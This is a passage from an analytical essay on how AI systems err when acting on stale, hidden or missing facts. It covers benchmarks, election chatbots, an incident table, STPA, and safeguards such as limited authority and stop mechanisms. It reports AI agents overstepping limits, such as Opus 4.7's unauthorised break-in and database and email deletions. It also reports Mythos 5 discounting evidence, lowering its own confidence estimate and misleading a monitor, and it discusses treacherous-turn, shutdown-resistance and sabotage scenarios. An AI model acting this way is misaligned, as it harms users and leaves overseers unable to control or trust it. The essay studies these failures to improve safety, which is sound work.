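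The argument about scoring is mathematically sound, but how much it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring systems. Their theory also excludes errors that depend on context outside the prompt. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobiles. The cold house was an error of this kind. Under a scoring system that penalised wrong answers, the thermostat agent would learn to allow for errors in the calendar only if its training included some wrong calendars.

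### Newer models on the same kind of test

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses scoring close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. It contains difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Correct answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty. The score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

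When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores. Small differences between models mean little, however, and Fable 5.1 itself had scored 43 in an earlier Artificial Analysis listing.

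Knowing more is only part of the improvement. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. By autumn, Gemini 4 Argon had reduced that figure to 4%. A low rate isn't impressive by itself, though. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B once had the lowest rate of all, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything.

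Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its published net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, Carbon's score would still be positive, but Fable 5.1's would be about −130.

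These two models have similar overall ability on this test, so capability alone is unlikely to explain their different error rates. Developers seem able to train a model to admit ignorance, and some have put more effort into it than others. That is encouraging, but the test only covers facts that a model might have learned in training. It does not cover facts that no model could have learned that way, such as an old man's move into his daughter's spare room on Tuesday.

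### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails to notice a gap may make the same mistake every time, or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of error by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the total error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another.

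Suppose the dog weighs 20 kg, so the right dose is 100 mg. A model told the weight answers 90 mg half the time and 130 mg the other half. Its average answer is 110 mg, which is 10 too high, so the squared bias is 100. Each answer is 20 away from that average, so the variance is 400. The total error is 500, and 80% of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call this percentage "error-incoherence". They used equivalent formulas for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

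One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones were considerably less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the effect was not just due to harder questions taking longer.

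Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

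A model can become more consistent even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If total error falls from 10 to 4 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 75%, variance falls from 5 to 3.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would count against some accounts of misalignment, but it supports the imperfect-information argument less directly than it seems to, because their formula sorts errors by consistency, whatever the cause. If the owner leaves out the weight and the model always assumes a 10 kg dog, its answer will be 50 mg every time. Its variance is then zero, and all its error counts as bias. An outdated database would have the same effect, because every run would start from the same false entry. Many errors from imperfect information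 would therefore count as bias, which Hägele and colleagues associate with misalignment.

Their tasks also had clear right answers, and they believe training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong objective. Where it has, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Mythos 5 may be an example, because it consistently dismissed evidence that its targets were real.

The distinction between bias and variance still helps in choosing a remedy. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A company can reduce random errors by asking a model several times, but this won't correct an error caused by an outdated record. An agent can't average actions such as deleting a database, but it could compare several plans before it acts, which would take more computation.

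### Voting deadlines as a test of stale facts

Voting rules differ between American states and change between elections, so a chatbot that relies on last year's page may give a voter the wrong date. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven systems before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The systems were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

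In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers was outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Error rates depended more on the system than on the question, which suggests that much of the problem was avoidable.

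Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Voters who rely on a date that is too late may lose the chance to vote, while a date that is too early would only make them hurry. A chatbot that isn't sure of the date should therefore refer people to the election office, even if its best guess is probably right.

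McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and asked the companies to respond. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to provoke a particular response and did not reflect normal use. This seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, since the questions about voting came from ordinary searches.

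Even if Anthropic is right about the interface, users of other companies' products built on it would still receive the less protected answers.

Abstaining has drawbacks here too. The systems gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets no answer may be safer than one who gets a false deadline, but still doesn't know when to register.

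Chatbots that look things up online can still give outdated or wrong facts. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports what happened when The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides covering addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot. Across more than 3,000 guides, errors often came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these did not prevent significant mistakes.

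Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers in 2024 rated about half of AI models' answers about elections inaccurate. One model answered that Californians could vote by text message. In September, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a later study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The October figure of 13.9% is lower still, but the three tests used different questions and standards, so they don't establish how fast the answers are improving.

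NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The chatbots had declined to respond to 31% of prompts in 2024 but declined none in 2025. Because they answered every prompt, they both repeated and corrected more false claims than before, so they had probably not become worse at recognising falsehoods.

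In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, a more favourable result. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class did as well with a search engine. A fair judgement of chatbots' errors has to allow for the fact that they replace other imperfect ways of finding things out.

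### How total harm can rise while error rates fall

The total harm from mistakes is roughly

number of uses × error rate × average harm per error

If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of errors rises by half. Total harm grows further if each error does more damage.

About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Demand can also jump when mistakes matter most. Questions about elections or voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week some time before the 2026 midterms, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and more than 5% on Election Day, according to its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the total number of conversations was similar, Claude's error rate on these questions would have had to fall by about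 90% to keep the number of wrong answers the same.

The average harm per error depends on what a system can do. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, she may still see the right date on a poster or hear it from a neighbour. An agent she has asked to register her in time may act on the wrong date and miss the deadline. Stein's figures on agents' tools suggest that agents' authority to act for users is growing.

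Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and each error is independent, it will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. A better agent that errs on only 0.5% of steps but receives 400-step tasks will finish only about 13% of them without an error. Real agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes, and METR's measurements show that they are completing steadily longer tasks, so in practice reliability has improved quickly. But people may respond by giving them even longer tasks.

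People may also check less as errors become rarer. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the mistakes, 2% of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the error rate drops to 4% but users trust the system more and catch only 25% of the mistakes, that share rises to 3%.

The more accurate system can still be worth using even if it makes more mistakes in total, because more use also means more correct answers. Some of the people who ask a chatbot for a deadline would otherwise have guessed. Waymo's cars will have more crashes in total as they drive more miles, but they may still prevent crashes overall if they replace human drivers who would have had more. An agent that does work nobody did before doesn't replace any human mistakes, so all its mistakes are additional, and its benefits have to come from the work itself.

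## What the cases share and which checks would have helped

The table compares the main cases. "Discounted" means that a system had evidence of the truth and dismissed it.

| Case | False belief | State of the fact | Who or what acted | Speed | Could anyone undo it? | What stopped it, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school, 2026 | The school was part of a naval base | Stale label, hidden correction | US commanders, using Maven | Label wrong for years, strike on the war's first day | No | Warnings and repeated reviews failed |
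| Chinese ship, 2026 | The cargo was nuclear parts | Hidden: readers did not know that a chatbot had identified it | An analyst, then commanders | Not public | Yes, until a boarding | Officials re-examined the report |
| NORAD alarm, 1979 | A Soviet attack was under way | Hidden: the screens showed test data | Warning computers and duty officers | About six minutes | Yes, until a launch | Officers checked the raw sensor data |
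| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Five American missiles were coming | Missing: radar could not yet see that far | Warning computers and Petrov | Minutes | Yes, until a launch | Petrov's judgement |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Real systems were simulated | Hidden by a false briefing, then discounted | The model alone | About 1,400 actions over hours | Only partly | Nobody noticed until a later review |
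| Opus 4.7's break-in | It had permission | Hidden | The model alone | Hours | Only partly | Nobody noticed until a later review |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | The woman was beside the car | Hidden from the rule that chose the next move | Driving software | Under nine seconds | No | An apparent wheel fault |
| Ash's email reset | The reset had deleted the secret | Missing: Ash never checked | The agent, with the wrong person's approval | One command | Yes, by hand | Its owner found out afterwards |
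| Summer Yue's inbox | It was free to delete emails | Hidden: a summary had dropped her instruction | The agent alone | Too fast for her to stop by phone | Mostly | She ran to the computer |
| Opus 5's database wipe | The program was safe to run | Hidden or overlooked | The agent alone | One command | Mostly, from backups | It stopped after the damage |
| Chatbots on voting | Old rules still applied | Stale | Voters who relied on the answer | Days | Not after the deadline | Voters had to check for themselves |

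In every row except the Soviet alarm, the deciding fact was available somewhere when the error happened. An analyst had noted the school in Minab, and Yue knew what she had told her agent. Most of these cases therefore required getting existing information to the decision-maker rather than collecting more data. The choice of cases probably exaggerates this pattern, because investigators can rarely reconstruct an accident whose cause nobody recorded.

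Speed explains less of the harm in these cases than one might expect. The error that killed the most people, a wrong label at Minab, was also the slowest to cause harm, having stood for at least seven years.

### Locating the fault with STPA

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such faults before an accident. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a "process model", which represents the state of the process. If that model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even though every part works as designed.

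For the Cruise taxi, the four steps of the method would run as follows.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the states that lead to them. Here the loss is a serious injury, and the dangerous state is a car moving with someone underneath.
2. Draw the control structure. The driving software commands the motor, brakes and steering, while lidar, cameras and wheel sensors report back.
3. List the commands that could be unsafe. A command can be absent when the car needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or too long or short. "Pull over" does harm if someone is under the car.
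4. Ask why the controller would give that command. The collision rule placed the woman beside the car because it used tracking data that covered only one of her legs.

On this account, the fault was a missing connection. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but nothing carried that information to the rule that chose between stopping and pulling over. An engineer who thought of a person under the car could have found the flaw on paper, whereas Cruise's cars might have had to drive tens of millions of miles to reveal it.

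*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to list ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. It treats a human as the controller and the AI as part of the controlled process, so the process model is the human's picture of the AI. That picture can be wrong because the AI is more capable than tests suggested, because it is less capable than its job requires, or because conditions have changed since the tests. The human may also see the danger but leave the system running because too much depends on it.

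Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chats for bomb threats, and many of the entries applied. This is a weak test because they invented the case. STPA can handle systems in which an AI is the controller or advises a human controller, but they left such systems out of their list of AI-related causes, so it doesn't cover the robotaxi or Minab. They leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people, and accept that no method of this kind guarantees a complete list of hazards.

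Their most useful point for these cases is Leveson's finding that safety controls often decay. Organisations relax after a period without accidents, and people's understanding of a system goes out of date. After an accident, investigators tend to address only the event that triggered it. At Minab, that would mean correcting one database entry. A more lasting repair would be to connect the analyst's tool to the target database and look for other notes that never arrived.

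### Recording the age and source of each fact

A chatbot that can see the date on an election page has a reason not to rely on last year's deadline. A source label would have helped even more with the Chinese ship, because readers would have known from the start that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A date would not have helped the Cruise taxi, because its data were only fractions of a second old.

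At Minab, the military already had this check, but by CNN's account commanders bypassed its warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 1,000 first-day targets carried such a warning and that re-checking each took two hours. The work would take 30 analysts a full working week, and under pressure commanders might well ignore all 600 warnings. A list that put targets near homes and public buildings first would have given them a set small enough to finish re-checking.

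Dates can also mislead. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting the label. If the database had stamped the entry with a new date after each review, the false label would have looked current. The useful date is when someone last confirmed the particular fact, and few records store it. Central Command's revised procedures, under which Maven flags inconsistencies as well as old data, may help.

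### Confirming from an independent source

Officers ended the 1979 alarm by checking sensors that did not depend on the faulty computers. Checking an independent source in this way would have caught more of the errors in the table than any other single check on information. An internet search could have found the school, and Claude Opus 5 could have listed the contents of the database before running a program that empties whatever it is given.

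Checking takes time and staff, and the value-of-information formula gives the most that a check is worth. The burden might be small for agents, because only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. An agent that checked only before those would pause about once in 125 actions. But it would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and Opus 5 may not have known that its command would wipe anything.

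Sometimes there is no time to check a second source, as when Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out the missile warning. A second source may also depend on the first. The agents Doug and Mira messaged an account to ask whether an impostor had taken it over, then treated the reply from that account as confirmation.

A human reviewer who sees the same bad record adds little for the same reason. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, ten because the record is false and ten because someone misread a correct record. A careful reviewer with the same records might catch nine of the misreadings but none of the false records, leaving 11 errors. A second, equally careful reviewer would still leave about ten. If the military instead followed the first review with an internet search that exposed half of the false records, six errors would remain.

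### Automation bias among reviewers

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong advice from an AI even when they could have caught the error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in 38, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted wrong advice in somewhat more than 7% of the cases where they received it. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger.

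*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they overlook a problem when the software raises no alarm, which is the error Bloomberg's sources described at Minab.

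Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes, and re-verifying a target is much more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

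Other evidence suggests that specialists resist bad advice fairly well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects. Five of the other six used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. So the laboratory results may overstate how readily a target analyst accepts what software recommends. But even a sceptical specialist can't correct a false record without something to compare it with.

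### Asking or abstaining when unsure

An instruction to stay still whenever a person's position was uncertain might have prevented the worst of the Cruise crash. But it would have worked only if the software had registered the uncertainty, and the software had instead classified the impact as a side collision. Yue's agent had even less to prompt it to ask before acting, because its record no longer contained the instruction to wait.

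A confidence threshold is also easy to get around if the system sets its own confidence. Mythos 5, for example, lowered the probability it gave that its target was real after Anthropic asked why it was continuing. Another program or a person would need to estimate that probability, or at least keep the system's first estimate.

Frequent questions annoy people, and they can go to the wrong person, as when Ash asked Natalie instead of Chris.

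Withholding an answer can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians working with an AI system that gives no advice when it is unsure. Withholding advice reduced the overall harm from bad advice, but clinicians missed the condition more often (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. If so, a message that the system could not decide should work better than a blank space. In a few jobs, even withholding an answer is unsafe. If Petrov had declined to judge the alarm, his superiors would have had even less information.

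### Limiting authority

Unlike the checks so far, limiting what a system is allowed to do works even when nobody suspects that a particular fact is wrong. If the developer had given Claude Opus 5 read-only access to the live database, the model could not have emptied it, whatever the model had misunderstood. Yue could similarly have let her agent label emails but not delete them.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer organisations a scheme that classifies agents by the actions they can carry out, such as running code or making payments, and recommend stricter controls for agents that can do more. They prefer this to a list of approved tools because one tool can allow many actions, as Ash's email reset showed. They still expect significant risk to remain after several controls are in place.

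A supposed limit may not exist, as with the lack of internet access assumed in Anthropic's exercises. Human approval is an even weaker check if the approver has the same false information. In the Minab case, according to the Turkish news site Harici, a target could be added to the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent that can't delete anything can't tidy an inbox, so owners have a reason to loosen the limits after a few good weeks. Restrictions may be the most effective of the five checks for agents, but they are also the one people are most likely to give up.

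### Stopping and undoing

In the agent cases, undoing the damage has worked better than stopping the agent. William Baude, for example, recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox. The agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds was removing about 470 a second, so anyone who took ten seconds to react would already have lost some 4,700.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them, and a halt at one may leave the others running. Commands the model has already issued may still take effect after someone stops it, and the program may switch to another tool if someone cuts one off. Halting the agent at any of these places does not recall an email it has sent or reverse a payment it has made.

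For that reason, Perez proposes a compulsory delay between some instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a database could keep deleted records recoverable. Recoverable records would have made Opus 5's wipe only a nuisance. The delay would slow legitimate work, and Perez would allow exceptions where waiting is dangerous. It also helps only if someone checks during the delay. A ten-minute hold on Ash's emails would have helped only if Chris had been reading the queue.

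People must also be willing to use a stop. In February 2026, a man was trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. In Perez's data on AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in 972 cases. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it with the means available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built it or had the authority to use it. These counts are rough, because the two language models that coded the incidents agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible.

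### Incident reports for agents

Aviation investigators trace an accident from the crew's error back through supervision to the airline's decisions. Ezell and colleagues want incidents involving AI agents to be investigated in a similar way. If text on a malicious web page hijacks an agent, for example, the agent's developer can improve how it filters inputs, and the company using the agent can block the page.

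Investigators would need the agent's activity log, documentation of the system and information about its tools. With these, they could probably determine whether Opus 5 knew which database it was about to empty, and whether a summary dropped Yue's instruction. Logs contain private messages and browsing histories, so Ezell and colleagues separate what every report should include from what companies should keep and give investigators on request. Investigators would also have to read the log carefully, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's own monitor.

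The law requires much less. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. The European Union sets deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents. According to Perez, none of these laws provides for publishing individual reports. An agent that wipes a small firm's database would probably fall below the thresholds, so the most common errors from outdated or hidden facts would go uncounted.

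Companies that use AI often notice a failure before the system's provider does. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the EU's AI Act requires the company using it to inform the provider first and then the regulator. Perez argues that the company should inform both at once, because the provider has an interest in keeping the system running.

### A legal duty to keep agents stoppable

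Perez examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but doesn't define that state. Stopping an agent halfway through rebuilding a database could be worse than letting it finish.

Under Perez's proposal, whoever controls each of the six places would have to maintain a working way to stop the agent there and use it when a regulator orders them to. Emergency orders would have to include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short time unless renewed. Someone would also have to authenticate each order. Otherwise, an impostor could shut down a hospital's software as easily as a researcher calling himself Chris took over Ash.

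A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, but Congress has not enacted it. It would require large developers to be able to cut off access, suspend a pattern of use or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a serious incident. The bill doesn't cover the processors or the power supply.

No regulator could have intervened in the fast cases in the table. This kind of duty would matter more when many copies share a fault, because regulators can learn of it from the first accident and act to prevent others. California did this when it suspended Cruise's driverless permit, though the order came three weeks after the crash.

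An order to stop can also rest on imperfect information. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July.

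## The comparison with takeoff accounts

Read-only access, backups and compulsory delays help only while people can still overrule an AI system or repair what it has done. People who see takeoff as the main danger expect to lose both abilities. In their view, a system far more capable than its supervisors could get round all these controls, and if it had the wrong goals, nobody would have a chance to correct those goals.

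### Wrong goals and no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what goals it might have, and that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Suppose a shipping company gives an extremely capable AI system the single goal of delivering as much freight as possible. The system could deliver more with extra ships and computing power, and nothing if someone switched it off. It would therefore have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody had asked it to do either.

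Such a system might also behave perfectly for years. If developers retrain any model they catch misbehaving, a model with the wrong goals does best by cooperating until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behavior is very weak evidence that a system is safe, even though people normally come to trust a machine by watching it work well.

Developers could avoid the problem by choosing a system's goals exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to do this, because training rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it. Evolution likewise favoured people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception. Engineers normally find such mismatches by trial and error. The book compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but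 can't repair after launch. If a probe fails, only the mission is lost, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed superintelligence to kill everyone.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. An American company automates its research, and one of its models secretly sabotages the work meant to keep it under control. Staff find signs of the sabotage, and the company has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. The story has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise on the Effective Altruism Forum as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

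Dario Amodei is less certain of disaster. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that AI might be building its own successors within a year or two, but he doubted that training must make models seek power. He expects stranger failures. For example, a model might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player, including humanity. That catastrophe would begin with a false belief about the model's surroundings, like the one Mythos 5 held during its break-in, so it could also count as a case of acting on imperfect information.

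### Whether self-improvement would speed up

A takeoff requires each round of self-improvement to come faster than the last. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to double the efficiency of its AI software, and each doubling lets it run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. Later doublings need more work because researchers use up the easy ideas first. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take nine months and the tenth less than one month. After those ten doublings, which would take under four years in total, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second will take 15 months and the tenth more than seven years.

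In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that progress will speed up because AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. A laboratory can test whether a new training method works, and AI systems are good at trying many ideas and combining methods from neighbouring fields. An OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem this way in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI rarely comes up with deep new theories. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because laboratories mostly want methods that work and have made great progress without much theory.

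Some acceleration has already happened. Researchers from METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

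The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. People outside the company therefore have to judge without the best evidence how close a takeoff might be.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) collects the arguments on the other side. Ramez Naam points out that AI could still automate only short stretches of the research process, and that faster progress will need ever more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which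 would put the laboratory closer to the slow case above.

Research also requires judgement, which is hard to score automatically and so hard to train. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI speeds up every part of research except choosing what to work on, that choice will eventually limit how fast research can go.

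### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the speed of self-improvement matters much less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capability may rise without limit. But a system gains power largely because people connect it to things, and people can choose not to.

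Most takeoff accounts assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on limiting AI systems' power, with methods that include giving each system only the access its job requires, making its actions reversible, and adding automatic cut-offs. They are also sceptical that AI will greatly surpass people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

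"AI as Normal Technology" argues that ordinary business will filter out dangerous systems. If a robot sent to a shop to fetch paperclips quickly breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. The paper cites self-driving cars, where Waymo prospered while Cruise and Uber failed, as evidence that the market rewards caution.

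The cases in earlier sections only partly support this. Cruise lost its permit after one terrible crash, as the filter requires. But a trial in a less important setting won't reveal a fault that appears only in the important one, as with Summer Yue's two inboxes. The filter works mainly by correcting a system after its first serious failure. That is good enough as long as people survive the failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would not survive such a failure from a superintelligence.

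Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm from AI accidents to be mostly local, as with accidents at nuclear power stations. They exclude military AI, which they agree is a concern, so neither Minab nor the Chinese ship report is evidence against their view. They also accept that one company could become so dominant that a mistake by its agent could wipe data from almost every consumer device.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the September 2025 follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why the earlier essay said so little about self-improvement. It argues that the main limits on AI are external. A hospital still has to change its procedures, and a regulator still has to approve a product, however well the software redesigns itself. On this view, neither a technical breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about whether AI is a normal technology.

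That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position hard to test with benchmarks. However, they accepted a clearer test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* writers, published in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade. The *AI 2027* writers agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until then.

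The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The debate over control is partly about who does the controlling. Least-privilege rules restrain an agent in an office, but an AI company that automates its research gives its models the computers, code and training runs they would need to escape restraint. Hospital procedures and product regulators don't constrain what the models do inside the company's laboratory.

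Newport (2026) goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that many key innovations are still missing, and that larger language models won't supply them. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares some of these doubts but warns against relying on them. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only how fast and how far AI will go, and that people who expected rapid progress have the better forecasting record. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

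### Powerful systems that still make mistakes

Superintelligence, if it comes, might not be extremely competent, though both camps assume it will be. A system that tries something new, such as an experiment in unexplored physics, has no records of earlier attempts to learn from. It will lack some of the facts it needs, and the only way to find them may be to try and fail. A mistake in a small experiment does little harm, but one in planetary-scale engineering could kill everyone, even if the system's goals were good.

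Two objections limit this worry. Humans make mistakes too, but that has done little to protect chimpanzees from humans, so an AI system could err often and still win any conflict with humanity. An extremely capable system might also learn from simulations instead of dangerous trials. But a simulation is only as accurate as the laws and measurements put into it, so a system that doesn't know a law of physics can't include that law in its simulation.

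Overconfidence raises a similar question about less capable systems. A competent agent that keeps overestimating its chances of success should notice when it compares its predictions with results. If so, general overconfidence should disappear before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause extinction. But an agent has no results to compare for rare or unprecedented actions, and the first AI systems capable of catastrophe might also learn from their mistakes much more slowly than people do.

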